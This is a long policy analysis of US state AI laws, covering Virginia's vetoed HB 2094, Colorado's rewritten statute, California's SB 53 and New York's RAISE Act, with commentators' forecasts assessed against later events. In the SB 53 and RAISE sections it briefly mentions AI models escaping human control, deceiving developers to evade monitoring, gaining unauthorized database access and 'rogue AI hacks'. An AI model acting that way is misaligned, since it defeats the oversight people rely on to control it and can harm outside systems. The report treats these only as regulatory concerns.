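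Business groups had made the same points to Youngkin. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto on February 19, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and that nobody had properly studied the effect on small businesses. Chamber of Progress told Virginians to enforce "the laws already on the books" and warned that startups would suffer most. Ball had also made the argument about existing law, but Youngkin didn't mention the material that set Ball's essay apart, which was the EU, the working group and the 17% estimate.

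He was probably wise to leave out the EU. CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* (2025), a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the bill borrowed from the EU act in its definitions, its exceptions and a rule on labeling AI-generated content, but concluded that the differences were much larger. The EU act sets technical requirements for each high-risk system, so a company with ten of them has to bring all ten up to standard. Virginia's bill placed duties on the company and set no technical requirements for its systems.

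The same comparison only partly supports the reasons Youngkin did give. "Rigid" describes the bill poorly, because companies could meet many of its requirements by following a recognized industry standard of their choice. His concern about small organizations is better supported, because the bill put more of the work on deployers than on developers. CSIS asked readers to imagine a public school trying to implement ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard about fifty pages long.

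Consumer advocates also welcomed the veto. EPIC, a privacy group, said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the bill had so many exemptions that it would have been "almost meaningless in practice." So Maldonado's concessions had won over Verizon and the state's broadband association but driven away groups she might have expected as allies.

### Where the $30 million came from

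Many readers learned of the veto alongside an estimate of the bill's compliance costs. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) put "nearly $30 million in compliance costs" right after a sentence about the veto message, as if the figure came from Youngkin, but he gave none. Ogletree credited the number to unnamed "industry analysts."

The only estimate with a named author is ten times as large. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, wrote in a Cardinal News op-ed, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), that his group estimated the cost at $290 million. He also valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion.

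The group may have got those two numbers by applying the disputed European figure of 17%, which Ball had also used, to $1.71 billion. Seventeen percent of the full amount is $291 million. CEPS meant the figure only for high-risk systems, a tenth of AI, and applying it to a tenth of the $1.71 billion gives $29 million, or "nearly $30 million." The match may be a coincidence, and a misplaced decimal point would also turn 290 into 29, but the calculation closely fits both numbers.

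If the estimates did come from this calculation, neither is much of a guide to the bill's cost in Virginia, and the true cost could have been higher or lower. Both would rest on a 2021 study of different requirements and on the size of the AI industry, although many of the businesses with duties under the bill were employers, lenders and landlords outside that industry.

Virginia's estimate covered only the state's enforcement costs. The R Street Institute's *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* gives it as $425,475 a year for two lawyers and an investigator, and criticizes the lack of any state agency study of the wider economic effects. The criticism was fair, but without such a study the bill's opponents had no solid figure for those effects either.

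### Colorado rewrites its law

When Colorado Governor Polis signed his state's law on May 17, 2024, he expressed concern about a patchwork of state rules and a "complex compliance regime." Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed* (2025) also quotes his objection that the law regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, which Texas later avoided doing.

A month later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised businesses that they would keep working on the law. That work took almost two years. According to Reed Smith (2025), legislators introduced amendments a week before the 2025 session ended but shelved them, and Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and several members of Congress then asked for a delay. In a special session that August, the legislature moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

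Before that date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court for an injunction against the law. A December 2025 executive order had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department joined the challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the department challenged a "DEI provision." This was probably the clause that said using AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity was not discrimination.

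The court's order of April 2026 granted a joint request from xAI and Weiser, who had agreed to hold off on enforcement. The court did not rule the law invalid. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order as barring Weiser from investigating or suing over any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's upcoming request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covered any replacement law passed that session. If the court ruled on March 1, 2027, for example, Weiser's office could not pursue anything a company had done through March 15.

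By then the legislature was finishing a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The 2024 law never took effect, and the new one is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, admitted to CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive."

| Provision | What SB 26-189 did |
|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Dropped |
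| Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Dropped |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Kept, in a lighter form |
| Notice to people before a decision | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation and correction of wrong data after a bad outcome | Kept, with 30 days to send the explanation |
| Human review | Kept where "commercially reasonable," with new standards for the reviewer |
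| Enforcement only by the attorney general | Kept, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |
| Division of fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits | Added |
| Ban on contracts that make one side pay for the other's discrimination | Added |

Lawmakers also replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence," meaning that a system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Ranking people meets that standard, so the Denver owner with 200 résumés is still covered. The owner can now give notice through a link in the job advertisement, but has to send an explanation to each of the 180 applicants the chatbot eliminated. Those applicants can ask for human review, but a 12-person company might reply that rereading 180 résumés isn't commercially reasonable.

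If the owner does review a case, the reviewer needs training, the power to overrule the chatbot and access to the main evidence, and can't simply defer to the chatbot's output. Consumer groups had wanted something like this when they complained about rubber-stamping, but it applies only after a rejected person asks for a review. The chatbot's developer also gained, because developers are generally not liable when a deployer uses a system outside its intended or documented uses. This answers much of Ball's objection to making developers liable for discrimination by their customers.

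### Ball's twelve states

In his February essay, Ball predicted that without "some kind of major course correction," AI would be "the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history" within a year or two. He listed bills in twelve states and had heard rumors of bills in others. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) confirms the rumors, listing bills in six more states, including Arkansas and Vermont.

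| State on Ball's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| Virginia | Passed and vetoed, March 2025 |
| Texas | Sponsor replaced it; narrower law signed June 2025 |
| California | Bill still alive in late March 2025; privacy regulations on automated decisions later became final |
| Maryland, New Mexico | Dead or apparently dead by late March 2025 |
| Connecticut | Under threat of a veto in March 2025 |
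| Massachusetts, New York | Still alive in late March 2025 |
| Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska, Oklahoma | Introduced in 2025 |

By May 2026 none of the twelve seems to have enacted a law on Colorado's model. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) still described Colorado's approach as distinct because it covered many kinds of decisions and applied to both developers and deployers. California, Illinois, New York and Texas had passed AI laws, but these generally dealt with narrower uses or with transparency.

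California's privacy regulations came closest to what Ball feared, and his entry for the state had included "agency regulations". They require companies to give notice before using automated decision-making. They also let people opt out, which Colorado's new law doesn't. Even if California counts as half right, Ball's list was a poor forecast of new laws. His larger prediction is hard to score because it depended on whether there was a course correction, which he was writing to bring about.

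Supporters of the bills were no better at forecasting. After the Virginia veto, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Pluribus News that he didn't think "the sands are shifting," and pointed to strong bills in California, Massachusetts and New York. Fourteen months later, Colorado was still the only state with such a law, and it had just weakened it.

### Who changed the outcome

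Some of the governors' doubts predated the newsletter campaign. Polis had doubts, as did Connecticut's governor, whose veto threat killed a similar bill in 2024. Both are Democrats, which complicates the view in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) that the Virginia veto may have been a sign of growing partisanship on AI regulation.

The change of administration gave Republicans another reason to object. President Trump signed an order against barriers to AI development in his first week, and Davis Polk (2025), another law firm, wrote that Youngkin's reasoning mirrored parts of it. The R Street Institute cited the order in its letter to Youngkin. He didn't mention Trump, though, and he boasted of 10,000 new startups, so he might have vetoed the bill under any president. The federal role is clearer in Colorado, because the Justice Department went to court.

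Business opposition is the best documented. Business groups wrote to Youngkin and campaigned against HB 1709, and a company brought the Colorado suit. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the rewrite of Colorado's law to both industry pressure and the suit. But the state's leaders had been promising changes since June 2024, so the suit probably affected the timing more than the decision to revise the law.

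Ball and Thierer had their most visible effect on the Future of Privacy Forum. The forum became a target for R Street and the Mercatus Center, where Ball then worked, according to a news article that R Street reposted. Polonetsky withdrew a month after Thierer confronted him and twelve days after Ball's essay. He named neither of them but was plainly answering critics like them. His withdrawal came too late to affect the votes in Virginia, where legislators had passed the bill the week before. In Texas, free-market groups and the technology industry attacked the bill together, and Capriglione's new text doesn't show which of them persuaded him.

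## California's second attempt: SB 53, 2025 to 2026

The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional that its supporters break it into smaller bills on audits of frontier models, protection for whistleblowers at the companies that build them, and transparency requirements. He bet that if people put real effort into any one of these, "something sensible would emerge."

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered two of the three by the time it passed. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

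### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group to help California develop rules he could accept. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their assignment, as quoted in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, included a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, nearly the same thing Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for lacking.

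The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, called for "targeted interventions," according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify." GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Cuéllar co-wrote, explains that under this approach AI companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise. They have to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that the government can check their claims.

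The September 2025 Transformer newsletter article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that the experts had mostly recommended policies Newsom had just vetoed. The exception was legal liability, which they hardly discussed. Ball had written that liability was the only major part of SB 1047 to get much public debate, so leaving it out removed most of what people had disputed.

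Until that summer, SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding disclosure rules based on the experts' report. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed annual audits starting in 2030. For a few weeks, the bill had all three of Ball's pieces.

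### What the law requires

The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers," who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers have to do the following:

- Publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside evaluators, and then follow it.
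- Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarizing the risk assessments and their results.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- Report "critical safety incidents" to that office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
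- Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control.

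The law doesn't set a standard for a good framework. Suppose a company promises to run two tests before each release. It breaks the law if it runs only one, but not if it runs two poor ones. It can also drop the second test from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. They have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. But the law's fines apply only to large developers.

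| Provision | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, with a separate rule for fine-tuning | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue |
| Liability | Reasonable care, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No new standard of care; the company must follow its own framework |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
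| Audits | Annual, from 2026 | None |
| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models | No new one; existing agencies receive reports |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for later violations, after harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |

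SB 53 looks a lot like what Anthropic requested in July 2024. It has no identity checks and no catch-all category of harm, and its usual deadline for incident reports is the 15 days Anthropic wanted. It also lets the state fine a company before anyone is hurt if the company has no safety plan, ignores its plan or lies about it.

Anthropic had also wanted a developer to share the liability if a defect in its plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 leaves liability to existing negligence law. Transformer wrote that the published plans could still help judges and juries decide what reasonable care means.

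### How far it answers the 2024 critics

SB 53 addresses Ball's complaint about startups fairly well. A company with $20 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold has to publish about a page of facts about it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold, as Chau warned, but most of the duties won't apply to them. The revenue test leaves a gap, though, because a company that has raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing doesn't count as "large," however capable its model is.

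SB 53 also avoids the disputes over open-weight models, because it doesn't make developers responsible for other people's modified copies or stop anyone from publishing a model. It bans misleading statements but doesn't use perjury to enforce honesty, and it exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." That exemption protects honest mistakes more broadly than SB 1047 did in the spring of 2024.

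SB 53 also addresses part of SB 1047's fine-tuning loophole. It adds the computing a company uses for later fine-tuning to the computing it used for the original training, so the total can cross the threshold even if neither amount does alone. If a different company does the fine-tuning, it is less clear whether the two amounts are combined, because the definition of a developer depends on the computing that "the person has used."

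SB 53 did least to answer Newsom's own objections. Like SB 1047, it does not consider how people use AI, and most of its duties apply only to a few of the richest companies. It counts the computing used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions, which Ball had pointed to in OpenAI's o1. Legislators acknowledged the problem of smaller models only in the bill's findings, where they wrote that such models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that another law may then be necessary.

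### What came out of the bill

In September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns." These raised the revenue threshold for large companies from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

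The audits were the most important loss. Transformer wrote that without them the bill was more "trust" than "verify." ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the safety side, agreed that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. GovAI describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, but this overstates the bill, which gives no agency the right to test models or carry out routine inspections. Companies do have to keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years, which would help an investigator who already suspected a violation.

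Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change the definition of a large developer. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the legislature decides. This addresses Ball's warning about regulators who keep finding more to regulate, although under the July text, extending the definition to less well-resourced developers, or to those significantly behind the frontier, would already have required a new law.

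A less noticed amendment changed which incidents companies have to report. Under the July text, a developer would have had 15 days to report the theft of a frontier model's weights. Under the final text, it has to report the theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury." The July text also covered a loss of control over a model that damaged money or property, but the final reporting rule requires death or injury there too.

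This also weakens the 24-hour rule, because the rule applies only to critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A stolen model that might soon kill someone doesn't clearly fit any of the four.

The legislature also narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections. Transformer reported that the bill would protect independent contractors, but the legislature had removed them by September 5. The new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the narrower eligibility.

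"Illusion" is a little strong, because an engineer outside the safety team can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower law, as the new law states. But the older law may not help an engineer who believes a model is dangerous when the company has broken no rule. A safety researcher with the same evidence could go to the attorney general under SB 53.

### Who accepted it

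Ball was the most notable convert among the newsletter writers, though he had favored transparency rules since 2024. In September 2025, shortly after leaving the White House, he told Transformer he had "roughly 75% confidence" that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29. Ball doubted that disclosures about biological risks would reassure people worried about their jobs or their children, but he still thought the bill was "worth doing." In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, he called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices."

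Li changed her position more clearly. She had predicted that SB 1047 would devastate open source, but in a statement published by the California Governor's Office (2025), she, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote that SB 53 moved the state toward their report's principles. SB 53 omitted SB 1047's shutdown duty and its responsibility for modified copies, so she could support it without giving up her earlier objections. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also preferred SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047.

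According to Project Liberty, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in July to ask for their views on SB 53, and most companies stayed neutral. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but endorsed the bill on September 8, saying that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington." Meta said the bill was a step toward regulation that balanced safeguards with innovation.

They also had less to lose, because most of the covered companies already published safety plans and test results, though inconsistently. Mowshowitz described SB 1047 as fundamentally a transparency bill, which fits SB 53 much better.

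Committee staff still listed Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, and three more business groups as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. The staff warned that some of these positions might predate the latest changes. Transformer reported hearing that companies were now complaining, mostly in private, about paperwork and trade secrets.

In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law grants a small part of that request. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal rule, but not a European one, and only in place of the law's incident reporting requirements. The federal rule must be at least roughly as strict as those requirements.

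Some claims made after the signing were no more accurate than those of 2024. R Street's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* said that SB 53 let state agencies "unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe." No agency has that power, and a company can release a model that state officials consider dangerous as long as the company follows its own framework and reports honestly.

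### The harsher law that was supposed to follow

After the 2024 veto, some supporters of SB 1047 talked about joining forces with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to pass a much broader bill. Ball urged them not to, warning that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause." Hammond predicted that California's next attempt would "no doubt be SAG-AFTRA bill from hell," referring to the actors' union.

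Mowshowitz was less certain. He thought it "reasonably likely" that opponents would later wish they had helped design a narrow law based on computing power. If Newsom insisted on regulating uses and small models, he wrote, SB 1047 would come back "wrong" rather than stronger. He also listed several ways Newsom might change his mind.

Hammond was wrong about the next attempt. SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in nearly every respect, and its threshold is still based on computing power. Labor groups supported it, but their most visible gain in its text was three of the 14 seats on a group that would plan CalCompute, if the state ever funds it. Mowshowitz's main forecast was also wrong, in a way he had allowed for.

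California regulated particular uses of AI through separate laws. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that Newsom signed four AI transparency bills in less than a month. He also signed limits on minors' use of chatbots but vetoed a stricter bill.

By January 2026, Ball had found more substantive state bills than he could cover in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026). So many called themselves transparency bills that he no longer thought the word implied light regulation. The wave was not the revenge that people had predicted in 2024. Republicans introduced several of the bills he considered worst, including one in Tennessee that would have made it a felony to train a chatbot capable of forming an emotional relationship.

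California may still bring back parts of SB 1047. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 now sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. On September 18, 2026, however, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The first two correspond to the audits and shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

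### The first year

Nine days before that order, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The 2025 amendments probably made such gaps more likely. For example, the final law generally doesn't require a report if a model escapes its developer's control and does $5 million of damage to another company's systems without hurting anyone. The July text would have required one.

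GovAI's report says that once-hypothetical risks have been documented since SB 53 passed, including models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. This helps answer Newsom's 2024 demand for evidence. But it is hard to tell how much of that evidence the law produced, because incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests. The state's first anonymized reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027.

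Companies' own publications are easier to judge, but they can leave things out. Moses, an activist, complained that internal risk reports "consistently" underestimate threats and fail to disclose important information, including cases of rogue AI. SB 53 gives the public few ways to check that claim. No court seems to have decided yet what counts as breaking a framework.

GovAI notes that AI has advanced quickly in the year since SB 53 passed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that any state law on frontier models would cripple the industry. The progress doesn't show that SB 53 cost companies nothing, because nobody knows what they would have done without it, and firms that already published safety plans may have had little extra work.

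The year's events also don't test most of the forecasts about SB 1047. Li's prediction about open source depended on the shutdown clause and on developers' responsibility for other people's copies of their models. Chau's warning about ruinous fines for researchers depended on a duty to keep models reasonably safe. SB 53 has none of these provisions, so the survival of open-weight models under it doesn't prove Li or Chau wrong.

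The defenders' forecasts are just as hard to check. Mowshowitz expected audits to be cheap, but SB 53 doesn't require them. SB 813's voluntary system is still being set up, and the criteria for approving its auditors aren't due until May 2027.

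## New York's RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, about four weeks before Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill. The RAISE Act kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and once worked at Palantir, championed it with Senator Andrew Gounardes. Twenty-two Assembly members and one senator voted against it.

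### The bill as passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) put its duties on "large developers," defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. A smaller model also counted if a developer had spent over $5 million making it by "knowledge distillation," which means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with roughly the same abilities. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

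Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to:

- Put a written safety and security protocol into effect, publish it with redactions, and show state officials a nearly complete copy on request.
- Keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
- Adopt appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing crimes on its own.

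The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. SB 53 sets no such standard for a company's framework. A separate clause of the RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident," even if nobody was hurt. For example, the theft of a model's weights or a serious failure of the developer's controls counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm."

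The attorney general could seek injunctions and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have capped fines at percentages of training cost, which come to the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train. For a $1 billion model, SB 1047's maximum first fine would have been $100 million, ten times New York's.

### How the newsletters read it

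The most detailed newsletter account was Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (a rude abbreviation for "read the bill"). He went through the text section by section, called it "centrally a transparency bill," and strongly supported it, although he thought it insufficient on its own. Some opponents had argued that a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract a company during an emergency. Mowshowitz answered by drafting a two-sentence report, which said that someone had gained unauthorized access to a model and that the company was now more worried about it happening again.

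Mowshowitz was angriest at Chamber of Progress, whose Brianna January had called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups." He replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. The bill's text supports him for any startup that hadn't spent $100 million on frontier models, which is nearly all of them. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, warned of "compliance burdens" on small startups, but the bill placed none on them. Critics would have had a better example in Safe Superintelligence, a company with no revenue that the bill might cover, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

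Other critics repeated arguments from 2024. The day before the vote, Rinehart (2025) wrote in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that the bill wrongly treated models as the key point for ensuring safety. Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz had answered over SB 1047, signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, along with Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

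Ball doesn't seem to have published an analysis of the RAISE Act comparable to his essays on SB 1047. He was working in the White House when it passed, which may explain why he didn't write one that summer, but he had left by September, three months before Hochul decided on the bill.

Several readers described provisions that were no longer in the bill. An earlier version on the New York State Senate's website required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed both provisions on June 9, three days before the vote. McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* still listed audits among the bill's main points. Six months later, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a combination that no version of the bill contained: the audits from the earlier version,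 the $100 million threshold from the passed one, and the lower fines that Hochul had just negotiated. The legislature's website may have caused some of the confusion. A commenter on Mowshowitz's LessWrong post noticed that the site's download link led to an outdated text.

### Models trained to imitate larger ones

Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act ...* that legislators included the distillation clause to cover companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that reportedly trained its models through distillation. When Hochul proposed dropping the clause, one of Lapowsky's sources complained, "They just let China off the hook."

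The clause would have done little to regulate labs that distilled other companies' models. If a lab that had never trained a frontier model had spent $6 million distilling someone else's, it would have had a frontier model. But a company had to spend $100 million to count as a large developer, so the lab would have needed 17 such models before the bill gave it any duties.

Mowshowitz seems to have missed this too. He repeated a forecast from o3-pro, an OpenAI model, that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be making distillations that cost over $5 million. The bill would not have applied to the second six unless they had also spent $100 million on frontier models.

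The clause would have mattered more to the biggest companies. A developer that spent $200 million on its main model and $8 million distilling a cheaper version would have needed to test both, and could not have released the cheaper one if it posed an unreasonable risk. Without the clause, the cheaper model might have fallen below the compute threshold and been exempt.

### Was the release bar a negligence rule?

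Transformer explained the release ban as a way to make companies act on their own test results, because a company couldn't release a model if its tests found an unreasonable risk. But the clause didn't mention tests, so a court could have found a violation even if no test had found such a risk.

"Unreasonable risk" is a term from negligence law, and it leaves room to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. The rule therefore didn't impose strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it acted sensibly. But it was stricter than an ordinary negligence suit in one respect, because the state could act before anyone was injured. It may also have been stricter in another, because its wording didn't mention care.

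Read literally, the New York clause depended only on how risky a release was, whereas negligence depends on what the company should have known on the day of the release. A court would probably have judged the risk by what a sensible developer could have foreseen, but the text didn't say so. SB 1047's ban had the same gap. The two readings would differ if a company ran every test its competitors run and released its model, and a month later an academic found a simple trick that got the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Once the company learned of the trick, both readings would lead to the same result, because a careful company would fix or withdraw the model.

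Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI ...* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. A judge would have made that decision, but the attorney general's choice of whom to sue would still have given her a lot of power over a company with a release date to meet.

The AI Alliance told legislators that the bill would effectively block the release of open-source frontier models in the state. That was too broad, because a developer could still have published any model that wasn't dangerous enough to create an unreasonable risk. The fear was justified for more capable models, since the developer had to test whether modifying the model would increase the risk, and anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. The group also objected to liability for other people's misuse. That objection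 applies better to the earlier version, under which a developer could be responsible if it had made a crime "substantially easier or more likely." Under the passed bill, a developer could be responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm and the crime was a foreseeable and probable consequence that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced.

Mowshowitz misread the bill in developers' favor. He wrote that "deploying" meant giving outsiders access, but the bill's definition began with "to use a frontier model" and made exceptions for developing and evaluating models and for complying with the law. A company whose accountants used an unreleased model would have been deploying it, so the bar on release could also have stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally.

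### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul had until December 20 to decide on the bill. In the second week of December, Lapowsky reported that Hochul wanted to replace the entire bill with the text of SB 53, citing two people who had seen the governor's draft. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described the new text as nearly identical to SB 53. Hochul also reportedly threatened a veto, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

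The two sides reached a deal within about a week. On December 19 Hochul signed the June text, along with a memo recording that the legislature had agreed to change it. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The June text was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law, so the stricter version may technically have been in force for about a week, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

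The table compares the bill that passed with New York State Senate bill S. 8828, the amendment that replaced it, and with California's law.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Final RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Over $100 million spent training frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as final RAISE Act |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
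| Size of disaster | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Same as final RAISE Act |
| Safety plan | Must appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" risks | Must describe how the company "approaches" risks |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
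| Stolen weights | Report if the theft increases the risk of disaster | Report if the theft leads to death or injury | Same as final RAISE Act |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Oversight | Existing agencies | New office, with registration and fees | Existing agencies |
| Whistleblower protections | No | No | Yes |

The revenue test came from Hochul's draft, which also left out the distillation clause and the release bar and capped fines at $1 million. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that she was removing provisions the technology industry opposed, but no published account connects a particular deletion to a particular company. Lapowsky's sources said the draft went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked for, and that the group had preferred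 some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California.

Bores and Gounardes won some of it back. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits legislators with restoring the 72-hour deadline, including for incidents a company only reasonably believes have happened. They also secured the new office and the more demanding wording on safety plans. They probably won the higher fine for repeat violations too, since Davis Wright Tremaine mentions reports that Hochul wanted a flat $1 million.

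Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country." It was stricter than California's on deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, but it had no whistleblower protections. The faster deadline also matters less than it seems. Under the June bill, a company that discovered the theft of its best model on Monday would generally have had to tell the state by Thursday. Under the final law, it doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt. Both states' final laws also cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe, so Lapowsky slightly overstated the change in writing that reports would be due only after harm had occurred. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, called the differences between the two states "minor but meaningful."

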